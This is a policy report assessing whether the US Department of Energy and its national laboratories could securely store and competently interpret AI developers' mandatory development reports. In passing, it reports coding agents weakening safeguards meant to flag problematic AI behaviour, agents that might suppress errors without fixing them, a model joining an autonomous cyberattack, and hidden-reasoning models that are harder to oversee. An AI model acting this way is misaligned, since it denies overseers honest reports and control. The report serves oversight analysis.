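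The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request government records, but its fourth exemption allows an agency to withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the exemption covers commercial information that a company customarily keeps private, at least if the government has promised to keep it private too. The training method would almost certainly qualify.

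The method is therefore unlikely to get out through a public request. Agencies already withhold a great deal about AI. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the campaign group Protect Democracy sued for records about the government's framework for evaluating frontier models and received 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. But FOIA only governs how agencies answer requests, so it does not punish leaks by federal or contractor staff.

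The developer would have better protection if it had given Livermore the method under a cooperative research and development agreement, the usual contract for joint research between a company and a federal laboratory. Federal law forbids the disclosure of trade secrets that a laboratory obtains from its partner under such an agreement, and lets the government withhold commercially valuable results of the joint work for up to five years. The Department's model agreement requires the contractor that runs the laboratory to protect any information the partner has marked as proprietary. But these agreements are voluntary and cover joint research, so they would not cover a report that a company had to file by law.

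The White House relies on a similar bargain in a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers who volunteer early access to a model are to receive "intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the government had not released the resulting framework by mid-October, so outsiders can't judge how strong these protections are.

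Even without a research agreement, the contracts for running the laboratories generally require the contractor to respect restrictions on proprietary data. If Livermore's scientist talked carelessly about the method at a conference, they could lose their job and the contractor could lose money. Prison would be a serious risk only if the scientist had stolen the secret. The *Economic Espionage Act of 1996* sets a maximum sentence of ten years for taking a trade secret for someone else's economic benefit, or fifteen years for taking one to benefit a foreign government.

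These laws also restrict disclosure much more than use. If a federal researcher read about the method and applied it to one of the Department's own AI models, without telling anyone outside the Department, the *Trade Secrets Act* would probably not apply. The company might be able to claim compensation after the Department had already benefited, since the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution.

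A new statute could fix most of this in a few sentences. It could subject laboratory contractors' employees to the same penalties for leaks as federal employees, as the federal pesticide law already does for contractors who see manufacturers' data. It could also let agencies use the reports only to evaluate risk, and require them to withhold the reports when the public requests them. To qualify for FOIA's third exemption, which covers information that another statute makes confidential, the new statute would have to cite that exemption explicitly, as secrecy laws passed since 2009 must. The statute should also specify which congressional committees can read the reports, since FOIA's exemptions do not apply to Congress.

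### Decades of handling secrets

The Romney framework counted the Department's experience with Restricted Data as an advantage, and part of that experience would be useful for AI. The Department knows how to mark documents, restrict them to people who need them, train reviewers and check that staff follow the rules, and none of these skills depends on the subject being nuclear.

Other parts would transfer less well. The Department's reviewers rely on classification guides that specify which nuclear facts are secret and at what level. For AI, somebody would have to write the guides from scratch and decide, for example, whether the size of a training run is sensitive or only the training recipe. These guides would also need revising much more often than the nuclear ones, for which the Department's current minimum is once every five years.

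The Department's legal authority to protect nuclear secrets does not extend to AI reports, because it depends on the subject of the information, not on which agency holds it. If Congress directed AI development reports to the Department without changing the law, the Department would have much the same legal tools to protect them as the Commerce Department would.

The exception is a model that produces nuclear secrets. Zhang and Henderson argue that instructions for building a bomb could count as Restricted Data even if a model had assembled them entirely from public sources, much as Morland did. Perhaps only the dangerous outputs would be secret if a company keeps its model on its own servers and filters the answers, but the weights might be "born secret" if the company publishes them and anyone can extract the information. The Department therefore has a strong claim to the parts of a report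 that describe such outputs, which is roughly what the ATOMIC Act covers, but not to the rest.

### Extending "born secret" to AI

Congress could try to remove this limit by making certain AI methods secret from the moment they are invented. The investor Marc Andreessen said in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him in a meeting that the government had once classified whole areas of physics and could do the same for the mathematics behind AI. This is his account of a private conversation, not a published proposal. Zhang and Henderson make a more modest proposal, that the government explain when existing nuclear law applies to a model. They doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people can use AI to reconstruct nuclear secrets.

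The best argument for extending the law is that it would protect the method everywhere. A law that covers only the government's copy does nothing about a spy inside the company, which holds the original and has far more people who know the method. A "born secret" rule would also cover the company's servers and its employees' conversations, and would apply before any official had heard of the invention.

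But the same breadth creates a serious problem for free speech. Warren saw no plausible reason why the public needed technical details of the hydrogen bomb to debate nuclear policy. The debate about automated AI research does depend on technical details, such as how much of the work AI does and how quickly its contribution is growing, so a secrecy law could make it a crime to publish evidence that voters and legislators need.

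Scientists would also struggle to know which training methods the law covered, since similar mathematics can improve a chatbot, a weather forecast or a model of proteins. Restricted Data, by contrast, has a fairly clear boundary, because few people outside the nuclear field need to know how to build a warhead or enrich uranium. Even the nuclear statute says the government should encourage the spread of scientific information so that researchers can criticise each other's ideas.

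These restrictions would burden AI companies far more than they burdened SILEX. Many researchers at frontier developers are not US citizens, and they would need special permission to work on their own projects under rules like those for Restricted Data. AI companies also sell to the general public. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog" to the public release of a powerful general-purpose technology. Foreign cooperation would suffer too, because the Act forbids sharing Restricted Data with other countries except under formal agreements. If AI methods had the same status, a developer might need such an agreement before it could explain a new model to British government testers.

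Congress could avoid most of these drawbacks by making the report secret but not the method it describes. Officials and laboratory staff would face penalties for leaking what they had read, while the company's engineers could still use, discuss and publish their own work. Such a law would not stop a spy inside the company, but reporting to the Department or anyone else would not increase that risk.

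## Are the Department's people and computers secure enough?

The Department has vetted staff and isolated computers that could protect development reports well, and OpenAI has already trusted it with model weights. But the Department built its strongest protections for classified information, and most of a development report would be unclassified. Without special treatment, the reports would go onto ordinary office networks, which hackers have broken into more than once.

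### Clearances and need to know

The Department runs its own clearance system with two main levels. An L clearance roughly matches the Secret clearance used elsewhere in government, and a Q clearance matches Top Secret. L holders can read Restricted Data only at its lowest level, Confidential, so most serious weapons work requires a Q.

An up-to-date public count of the people who hold either clearance is hard to find. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Security* (2023) that, according to officials, "a significant percentage" of the Department's employees and contractors hold one.

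Even with an exact total, we would know little about who could read an AI report. Someone with a clearance can see a secret only if they also have a "need to know", a job-related reason to see it. The Department applies this rule strictly to weapons data. It sorts the most sensitive data into numbered "Sigma" categories, and a physicist with a Q clearance needs separate permission to read about, for example, how someone might set off a stolen warhead. Under a similar rule for AI, perhaps a few dozen named people would see a company's training methods.

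Nobody seems to publish the most useful number, which is how many people with security clearances understand modern AI. Los Alamos has a National Security AI Office, and the laboratory's scientists worked with OpenAI on biological risk before the company installed a model there. Many more cleared scientists use AI in their research, but a physicist can do that without being able to evaluate a scaling law.

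The Department could clear outside specialists, but this takes months. ClearanceJobs, a website for cleared workers, reported that an initial Top Secret clearance took 385 days in early 2018 (ClearanceJobs, 2018) and 109 days in early 2023. Its latest figures, in *Department of Energy Shares FY25 Q2 Security Clearance Processing Metrics* (2025), are 96 days for an initial Secret clearance and 239 days to reinvestigate someone who already holds a Top Secret clearance. All of these figures may be rough, since GAO found that 86% of the timing data it analysed from several agencies was inaccurate.

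Clearance investigators look for foreign ties, debts, drug use and dishonesty. They are much less interested in whether a laboratory scientist hopes to join an AI company next year, which could matter just as much for protecting a development report.

### Classified networks and computers

The weapons laboratories keep their classified computers on networks with no connection to the public internet. Los Alamos isolates the most sensitive nuclear records further by storing them on magnetic tapes in a robotic library instead of on an accessible network, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, an April 2026 report by Joshua Keating.

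In June 2026 NNSA opened a classified cloud service, built with Amazon Web Services, to connect its laboratories and factories. NNSA (2026) describes it as the first cloud authorised across the organisation to process Secret Restricted Data. With a system like this, experts at Livermore and Sandia could work on the same file without anyone carrying a disk between them. But one badly set permission could expose the file at every site.

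The laboratories also have classified supercomputers, and Los Alamos is preparing a new one called Mission. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Improving Time-To-Insight for National Security Science with ATS-5, Called Mission* (2026) gives a delivery date of November 2026 for the section designed to run frontier AI models. The rest is due in September 2027, and classified production work is scheduled for March 2028. Mission is intended to support the nuclear stockpile, so any tests of developers' models would compete with weapons work for computing time.

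A development report is mostly text and tables, so officials could store and read it on a few isolated computers in a guarded room. They would need a supercomputer only if they also wanted to run the developer's models.

The Department isn't the only possible host for that, either. Martin (2026) reported in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the Defense Department had signed agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks. CoreWeave and Leidos also plan to run a commercial AI cloud inside accredited data centres for intelligence and defence agencies, according to Constantin (2026) in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*.

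### OpenAI's models at Los Alamos

The main case of a developer entrusting model weights to the weapons laboratories began on 30 January 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) describes an agreement under which the company would work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at all three weapons laboratories. OpenAI would support their nuclear security work with "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice on AI safety from its own cleared researchers. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced the same day that Venado would move to a classified network.

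In May 2025 OpenAI representatives arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed guards and locked metal briefcases, Vox reported. The briefcases held the weights of o3, a model that OpenAI had released to customers the month before. Scientists first used it for a wide range of research. By late August the Venado supercomputer was on the classified network, where the laboratory said researchers would use it for national security problems such as how plutonium ages.

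In December 2025 OpenAI and the Department signed a memorandum of understanding that created a framework for sharing information and left specific projects to later agreements, according to OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). When Keating visited Los Alamos in January 2026, the laboratory was still running OpenAI's software on Venado, which was cut off from the internet. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing there, had been surprised by "how fast people became dependent on it."

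The arrangement is good evidence that a frontier developer will let the Department guard one of its most valuable assets. Anyone who stole o3's weights could have run the model without paying OpenAI and tried to remove its safeguards. There is no public sign that anyone has stolen them.

OpenAI's handover of a model to the laboratories is weaker evidence that developers would accept compulsory reports. OpenAI chose which model to provide, gained an important customer and kept some say over how the laboratories used the model. A reporting law would cover unreleased models and offer the company much less in return.

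Nobody can tell from a model's weights which experiments failed or how much of the research AI systems did. A development report would explain some of this, so it could help a rival build its next model even without the current model's weights. Los Alamos also received o3 as a tool for its scientists to use, not to audit OpenAI.

### Los Alamos from 1999 to 2007

The Department's worst security scandal began with an investigation into how China had learned about the W88, an advanced American warhead. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, and the laboratory fired him in March 1999. The following month, US intelligence agencies concluded that China had obtained at least basic design information on several modern US warheads through espionage.

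Prosecutors never charged Lee with spying, and the W88 information may not have come from Los Alamos. But investigators found that he had copied a large collection of weapons simulation codes from the classified network to an unclassified one, and then to portable tapes. Lee said he had thrown away the missing tapes, and the FBI never found them. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, and the judge apologised to him for the nine months he had spent in jail, mostly in solitary confinement.

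In June 1999 a panel of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, chaired by the former senator Warren Rudman, published *Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst*, a review of the Department's security. The panel called the Department "a dysfunctional bureaucracy that has proven it is incapable of reforming itself". It recommended moving the weapons programme either to a semi-autonomous agency inside the Department or to a fully independent one. Congress chose a semi-autonomous agency, NNSA, which began work in March 2000.

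The reorganisation did not stop the losses. Two hard drives with nuclear weapons information disappeared from a Los Alamos vault in 2000 and turned up weeks later behind a photocopier. In 2004 the laboratory halted most of its work after an inventory showed two classified disks missing. Investigators concluded that someone had issued bar codes for disks that never existed, but the stoppage cost more than $100 million.

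During a drug investigation in October 2006, police discovered another leak. They searched the home of a woman who had worked for one of the laboratory's subcontractors and found classified papers and memory sticks. The Secretary of Energy removed the head of NNSA the following January.

Except for the 2004 false alarm, these cases involved insiders or physical storage. Disconnecting a network from the internet doesn't stop an employee with a memory stick, so the laboratories kept fewer removable disks and moved classified work to desktop computers that store no data. These controls would also help protect AI reports.

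### Recent breaches and audits

Outside hackers have had more success with the Department's unclassified systems. In 2013 hackers took personal information on more than 100,000 people from an employee database. In 2020 the Department found malicious code on its business networks after suspected Russian hackers tampered with software from SolarWinds, but it said NNSA's national security functions were unaffected.

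The most recent major intrusion came through SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. According to Cyber Daily, a department spokesman said attackers began exploiting a previously unknown flaw at the Department, including NNSA, on 18 July 2025. The spokesman said the attack affected only a small number of systems. Exchange Monitor reported that Microsoft had identified three Chinese groups using SharePoint flaws against various targets since as early as 7 July.

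Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites an unnamed source who said that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been compromised. This is reassuring about nuclear secrets, though the statement came only days after the attack. It is less reassuring about development reports, because most of a report would be unclassified and officials could easily end up sharing it on software like SharePoint.

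The Department could better protect unclassified reports from outside hackers by keeping them on a classified network, but auditors have found weaknesses in how it watches its own people. *The Department of Energy's Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (DOE Office of Inspector General, March 2023) made six recommendations about the centre that is supposed to assess insider threats. Two months later, GAO found that the Department's insider-threat programme, then more than eight years old, still failed to meet seven of the 26 federal minimum standards.

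One of the seven requires agencies to monitor what users do on every classified network. The Department did not do this, and officials told GAO that they had not counted the stand-alone classified networks, which connect to nothing else. An AI company's secrets might be kept on a stand-alone network because a foreign hacker would struggle to reach it. But if nobody monitored the network, a dishonest person with access could copy a report with less chance of being caught.

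For 2017, the last year for which GAO had figures, the Department reported about 250 security incidents involving insiders and considered about 100 of them serious. Most were accidents, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system. A few were malicious, including one in which an official took nearly $500,000 in bribes.

The Department has since fixed part of the problem. A new order in December 2024 put the analysis centre under the official who runs the programme and set out contractors' duties in more detail. By spring 2026 the Department had carried out five of the seven recommendations in the 2023 review, according to GAO's tracking page. It had only partly dealt with the other two, which concern tracking auditors' findings and working out what resources the programme needs.

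In September 2025, the Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) opened an investigation into the company that runs the Department's Nevada test site, over classified information on unapproved computers at a laboratory in California. The notice was not a finding of guilt.

### Comparison with AI companies

AI companies hold the same information now, and their security is far from perfect. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal discussion forum and read employees' conversations about the company's technology. The public learned of the breach only when *The New York Times* reported it the following year. The Google engineer Linwei Ding copied hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI computing systems while secretly working with Chinese companies, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. Researchers at the think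 tank RAND concluded in 2024 that AI companies would need years of work and help from the government to protect their models' weights from the most capable states.

Government approval of a company's products doesn't settle the question of security. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models became available for federal work through an approved service only weeks after one of them took part in an autonomous cyberattack.

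Comparing the Department with AI companies by counting known failures would be unfair to the Department, because inspectors general and congressional auditors publish its mistakes, while a private company can often keep a breach quiet. Foreign spies have also targeted the Department and its predecessors since the Manhattan Project, long before any AI company existed. The Department probably protects information on its classified networks better than most AI companies protect their research, since those companies need thousands of employees to work quickly on connected systems. There is less reason to expect its ordinary office networks to be safer than theirs.

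Giving the Department a copy of a company's secret adds risk, however good the Department's security is, because the company still has its own copy. Suppose the company has a 10% chance of losing the secret in a given year and the Department has a 2% chance. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them loses it is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98), or 11.8%. Better oversight might justify that increase of 1.8 percentage points.

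The calculation leaves out one disadvantage of a central holder. A spy inside the Department, unlike one inside Google, might get reports from every frontier developer and learn which had the best method for each part of training. The Department could reduce this danger by storing each company's reports separately and giving few people access to more than one set. But it would need some people with that access to compare companies, and they would still be valuable targets.

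### The cost of classification

Classifying a report would make it harder to steal, but could prevent the government from discussing it with the people who wrote it. Suppose an analyst at Livermore notices that a company's training results resemble something in an intelligence report about a Chinese developer. The analyst's question to the company might be classified, in which case only cleared employees could hear it and the company could not keep a written copy in an ordinary office.

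OpenAI has some cleared researchers, but the engineer who ran the experiment may not be one of them. Foreign citizens generally can't obtain a Q or L clearance. An American could apply, but a Top Secret clearance took 109 days on average in 2023. Quarterly reports are roughly 90 days apart, so at that pace the company would file its next report before the engineer could discuss the last one.

Classification can shut people out. When Venado moved to the classified network, several unclassified research projects lost access to it, according to Vox, and this was one reason Los Alamos ordered new machines, Mission and Vision. Vision will be open to unclassified work, but NNSA does not expect Mission to be fully deployed until 2027 or Vision until 2028.

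The government could avoid much of this problem by leaving the company's report unclassified and classifying only what officials add from intelligence sources. Intelligence agencies already put a "tear line" in some documents, with a version below it that people with lower clearances, or none, can read. An analyst could use the same method to send a company an unclassified question.

The Department could keep the report itself on a separate unclassified network with no internet connection, limit access to a short list of readers, and record every file they open. Company engineers could then visit and discuss their own work without a clearance. The Department knows how to build this system, but it would have to pay for it, choose the readers, and monitor them more consistently than it has monitored some of its classified networks.

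## Do the laboratories know enough about frontier AI to interpret the reports?

The national laboratories know enough to judge whether a model would help someone build a nuclear weapon. They are much less ready to judge whether AI is speeding up AI research, which is the main thing a government would want to learn from development reports. None of them is known to have trained a frontier model, and most of their AI work serves science or weapons. But reading the reports would take only a small team, which the Department could probably hire or borrow.

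### Nuclear tests with Anthropic

NNSA began testing Anthropic's models in April 2024, starting with Claude 3 Sonnet. Its red team tried to get dangerous nuclear information out of the model. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

After a year of these tests, the two organisations began building a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories. This one separates worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about reactors, medicine or policy. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes the main difficulty as secrecy on both sides. NNSA could not show Anthropic classified information, and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations.

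To get round this, NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic, which turned the list into a classifier. Anthropic then used example prompts from NNSA to generate artificial ones (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the process.

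In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons, flagged none of the harmless ones, and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. For all three figures to hold, about 73% of the prompts must have been about nuclear weapons. If the test used roughly 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and the classifier could have flagged none of them even if its true false-alarm rate were 3 or 4%.

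Even a lower false-alarm rate would matter, because few people who ask about nuclear topics want a bomb. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 nuclear conversations are dangerous. A classifier with a 1% rate would flag about 100 harmless conversations along with those 10. When Anthropic ran the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic, it found false alarms, including conversations about news from the Middle East. A second tool, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's testers, who did not know it was running.

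The project is good evidence that NNSA can work closely with a frontier developer and turn secret knowledge into something the company can use. It provides little evidence of NNSA's skill in AI, since NNSA supplied the nuclear knowledge and Anthropic built the classifier.

### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, required the Department to develop a way to test AI models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, mainly through NNSA. The tests could use Restricted Data. The Department had to complete its first evaluations of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it and report to the president at least once a year. It also had to start a pilot project with facilities for classified tests on chemical and biological weapons.

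Biden gave most of the other testing to the Commerce Department, whose AI Safety Institute became the government's main contact for AI companies. Its tests would cover hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and harmful behaviour by models acting on their own. They would also cover a model's ability to "automate development and deployment of other models with such capabilities", which was the closest item in NSM-25 to automated AI research.

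President Trump rescinded NSM-25 on 5 June 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called it outdated. Its replacement, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gives the Secretary of Energy several tasks, such as sharing data and models with defence and intelligence agencies and helping companies protect their AI from theft. It does not repeat the duty to test models for nuclear risk. It assigns the Defense Department, acting through the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Director of National Intelligence to write standard test methods for AI in national security.

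No public presidential order now requires the Department to test models, but NNSA can still do so with companies that agree, because the new memorandum does not change any agency's legal powers. The president may have renewed the requirement in secret, since a classified annex to the memorandum was due within 90 days.

The executive order on frontier models that Trump signed three days earlier, on 2 June, also relies on another agency, the NSA, to run its classified benchmarks (Ropes & Gray, *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). The order covers only cybersecurity, but the law firm DLA Piper (2026) thinks similar arrangements could follow for nuclear, chemical and biological risks. NNSA would be the obvious choice for the nuclear part.

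### TRAINS and the energy testbed

The Department's laboratories also work with CAISSI, the centre at Commerce that evaluates frontier AI models and has the broadest testing role. CAISSI began as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice. In November 2024 it set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of agencies that share expertise and test models together. The Department of Energy joined at the start, with the NSA, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Defense and Homeland Security (Department of Energy, 2024). Pacific Northwest National Laboratory was one of ten national laboratories to take part (PNNL, 2024). By May 2026 the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

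TRAINS gives laboratory scientists regular contact with people who study frontier models professionally. But the taskforce tests what models can do, and a scientist could work on such tests for years without seeing how a developer allocates its compute or runs its experiments.

The Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026) describes a testbed that Lawrence Livermore opened in April 2026 with the Department's cybersecurity office. Staff there evaluate AI models that help to run and plan the energy system, including the electricity grid. This gives them useful practice in testing AI, but they mainly test whether a model is safe to use in the energy system.

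### Computers and models

The laboratories own some of the world's fastest computers for scientific simulation, but frontier AI developers now use far larger machines. El Capitan, Livermore's biggest computer, has about 44,500 processors and draws around 30 megawatts. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity, over 30 times El Capitan's power use, to come online in 2026. The Department plans to narrow the gap with Solstice, a system at Argonne with 100,000 Nvidia chips, but Elon Musk's xAI already had a cluster of 100,000 older chips in 2024.

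Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge, could in principle train a model large enough to fall under S. 2938, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. It has about 37,600 chips, each of which can do nearly 4 × 10^14 low-precision operations a second. At 40% of that speed, the whole machine would take about 200 days to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. But during that time, the Department would have to turn away every climate scientist and physicist who uses Frontier.

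Computing power helps the laboratories interpret reports because people learn how training AI models works by doing it. Chips fail in the middle of long runs, and a method that looks excellent in a small experiment may stop helping at a larger scale. Someone who has dealt with these problems is more likely to notice when a company leaves something out of its account of its progress.

Some laboratory scientists have part of this experience. In 2023 a team at Oak Ridge worked out how to train models with up to a trillion parameters (another word for weights) on Frontier, though it ran only short trials. Argonne has trained AuroraGPT, a language model for science with seven billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020.

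A few projects come closer to the concerns behind development reports, so the Department would have some relevant experience to draw on. Livermore researchers and academic colleagues used the Frontier supercomputer to train a small model that does some of its reasoning without writing it out. Methods like this could make advanced AI harder to oversee, because developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. Oak Ridge has also had a centre for AI security research since 2023.

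The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* describes the AI work at Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley as mainly a way to speed up scientific discovery. *A response to Partnerships for Transformational Artificial Intelligence Models*, the Foundation for American Innovation's submission to the Department about its AI programme, recommends that the Department get custom models by working with commercial developers or specialised research groups. The Department would supply scientific data that the companies lack. This division of labour may be sensible, but it would leave the companies with much of the knowledge of how to train general-purpose models.

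Other partnerships have the same limitation. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes the Trump administration's push for the laboratories to collaborate with frontier developers. Los Alamos already runs an OpenAI model on a classified computer. A scientist who uses such a model every day will learn its strengths and weaknesses, but not how many of the company's experiments failed or who had the ideas that worked.

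### Staff and pay

The 17 laboratories have more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the bill that Senators Manchin and Murkowski introduced in 2024. Probably only a small fraction of them have trained large language models, let alone at a frontier developer, but there seems to be no public count.

The laboratories can recruit such people more easily than most federal agencies can. An agency normally has to advertise a job, rank the applicants under civil-service rules and pay the person it hires on a fixed scale. A contractor that runs a laboratory can approach the person it wants and negotiate a salary. It can also hire foreign citizens for unclassified work, which matters because many leading researchers in the field were born abroad.

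Pay is still a problem. The Federation of American Scientists reports that people who join AI companies straight from a PhD often earn twice the pay cap for most government workers, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. The cap was about $195,000 in 2025, so a new PhD would earn roughly $390,000 and a senior researcher close to $1 million. Top researchers may also own shares in their companies. A laboratory can pay more than the civil service, but it would struggle to match these offers, and the Department reviews what its contractors spend.

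The Federation argues that public-interest work and the freedom to publish would attract researchers anyway, and notes that many industry researchers have sought university jobs at much lower pay. This argument is weaker for people who would read development reports, because they could publish very little of what they learned. A laboratory might have to let them spend part of their time on open research.

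### Judging the pace of research

When the weapons laboratories test an AI model's nuclear knowledge, they can check its answers against classified data that an AI company may not lawfully hold. Nobody has comparable reference data for the speed of AI research, so an analyst has to estimate it from indirect signs and needs to know which signs matter.

Weapons scientists have relevant experience with indirect evidence. The United States has not tested a nuclear explosive since 1992, so Livermore and Los Alamos assess ageing warheads from simulations, old test data and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They also review each other's conclusions. An analyst with this training would be quick to ask how uncertain a company's figure was. But warhead designs change slowly, and the laboratories have decades of records about them, while an AI company can change its training methods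 several times a year.

### A sample report from OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives figures much like those a development report would contain. It measures how coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks largely by themselves, affect the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), without human help the agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

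If an analyst at Livermore received these figures and had to advise the government on whether AI research is accelerating, they would first check how OpenAI decides that an agent has succeeded. OpenAI's earlier post *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains that an AI classifier judged the outcomes. OpenAI used estimates of how long each task would take a person and left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

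Leaving out tasks with unclear outcomes can greatly change the success rate. If agents attempted 1,000 tasks, 400 had unclear outcomes and 276 of the other 600 succeeded, the published rate would be 46%. If all 400 unclear tasks had failed, the true rate would be about 28%. OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, so the analyst would need the new rules and the number of tasks OpenAI left out in each month.

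The analyst should also check the AI judge. OpenAI could supply a random sample of a few hundred tasks for people to grade by hand. The graders would need to read the company's code and tell whether, for example, an agent had repaired a training system or only stopped the error message from appearing. Particular care is needed at OpenAI because the company reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

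A change in the mix of tasks can also raise the overall success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. If researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, and monitoring grew from 20% of the tasks to 60%, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents had not improved. That increase is almost as large as the one OpenAI reported. The company warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate.

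A good statistician could correct for changes in the mix of tasks by asking for monthly success rates for each type of task and recalculating the overall rate with a constant mix. Many people at the national laboratories could do this well without having worked at an AI company.

It is harder to know which tasks determine how fast the research moves. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* sorts AI research work into six categories because, without such a list, people tend to draw conclusions from whatever is easiest to measure. When OpenAI applied the list to its own agents in September, high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what they produced. If agents made half of all research work ten times faster and left the other half unchanged, the research as a whole would go only 1.8 times as fast, because the unchanged half would take up most of the time. A shortage of chips could make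 the gain smaller still.

Some of the most important evidence in the November report is qualitative. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports that the staff OpenAI interviewed attributed a sample of the ideas behind its GPT-6 Astra model to people. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, they said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining. This could mean that AI had begun to contribute ideas as well as labour. To judge how much it mattered, the analyst would need to know what the insights were, how much they improved the model and whether a person would soon have found them anyway. OpenAI would probably guard those details more closely than anything else in the report.

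Other figures could mislead a reader who didn't know how the company works. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. Agents may have done far more work, or part of the increase may have come from researchers switching to a more expensive model. To find out, the analyst would have to ask how much researchers used each model and at what price.

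OpenAI's September post has an even better example, about compute. In August the company imposed stricter security on work with its Astra model, and over the next week the computing power used by its Astra-class experiments fell by a further 59%. The company moved much of that capacity to other models, whose use of computing power rose by 17%. Those models had been using almost three times as much as the Astra-class experiments, so the increase made up for about 85% of the fall. An analyst who saw only the 59% figure might have told the White House that the new rules had slowed OpenAI down. Somebody familiar with AI companies would expect expensive chips not to sit idle, and would ask what they were being used for instead.

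Comparing companies would be harder still. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. According to the Rundown AI, "leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. OpenAI's 46% is the share of delegated tasks that agents finished. Neither figure measures speed, unlike METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Because the two percentages measure different things, they do not show that OpenAI had automated more of its research, though a government comparing them could easily conclude that it had.

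Former researchers from frontier developers would think of many of these questions immediately. A capable laboratory scientist could learn to ask them too, but would at first depend on the company to explain what was important, and the company has an interest in the answer.

### Rick Stevens's doubt

Rick Stevens, one of the Department's leading advocates for AI research, doubted that it should oversee the industry. Stevens ran the computing, environment and life sciences directorate at Argonne. In the summer of 2023 he helped to brief the Senate on a large AI programme that the laboratories wanted Congress to fund, and then described the pitch to a committee that advises the Department on scientific computing. *DOE Labs Pitching Major AI R&D Initiative to Congress* (Taylor, 11 August 2023) quotes him as saying that the Department was "probably not the right organization to be the lead on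 monitoring and regulation".

The remark carries some weight because Stevens was asking for a bigger role for the Department in AI. He argued in the same talk that only the Department and NNSA could lead responsible AI research with a strong focus on science, energy and national security. But Taylor's article gives no reason for his doubt, which may not have been about technical skill. He may have thought that a research organisation should not be a regulator. He also spoke before NNSA began its tests with Anthropic. Congress could respect his advice by asking the laboratories to analyse reports while another body made the rules.

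### Hiring and borrowing experts

Supporters of the Department can reply that it could acquire the missing expertise. The Manchin–Murkowski bill would have had it hire and train 500 AI researchers, but interpreting development reports would take far fewer. METR's assessment of Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks. If five developers each filed four reports a year and every report took as much effort, the work would total about 550 person-weeks a year. A dozen full-time analysts could do that, with some extra staff for security and legal questions.

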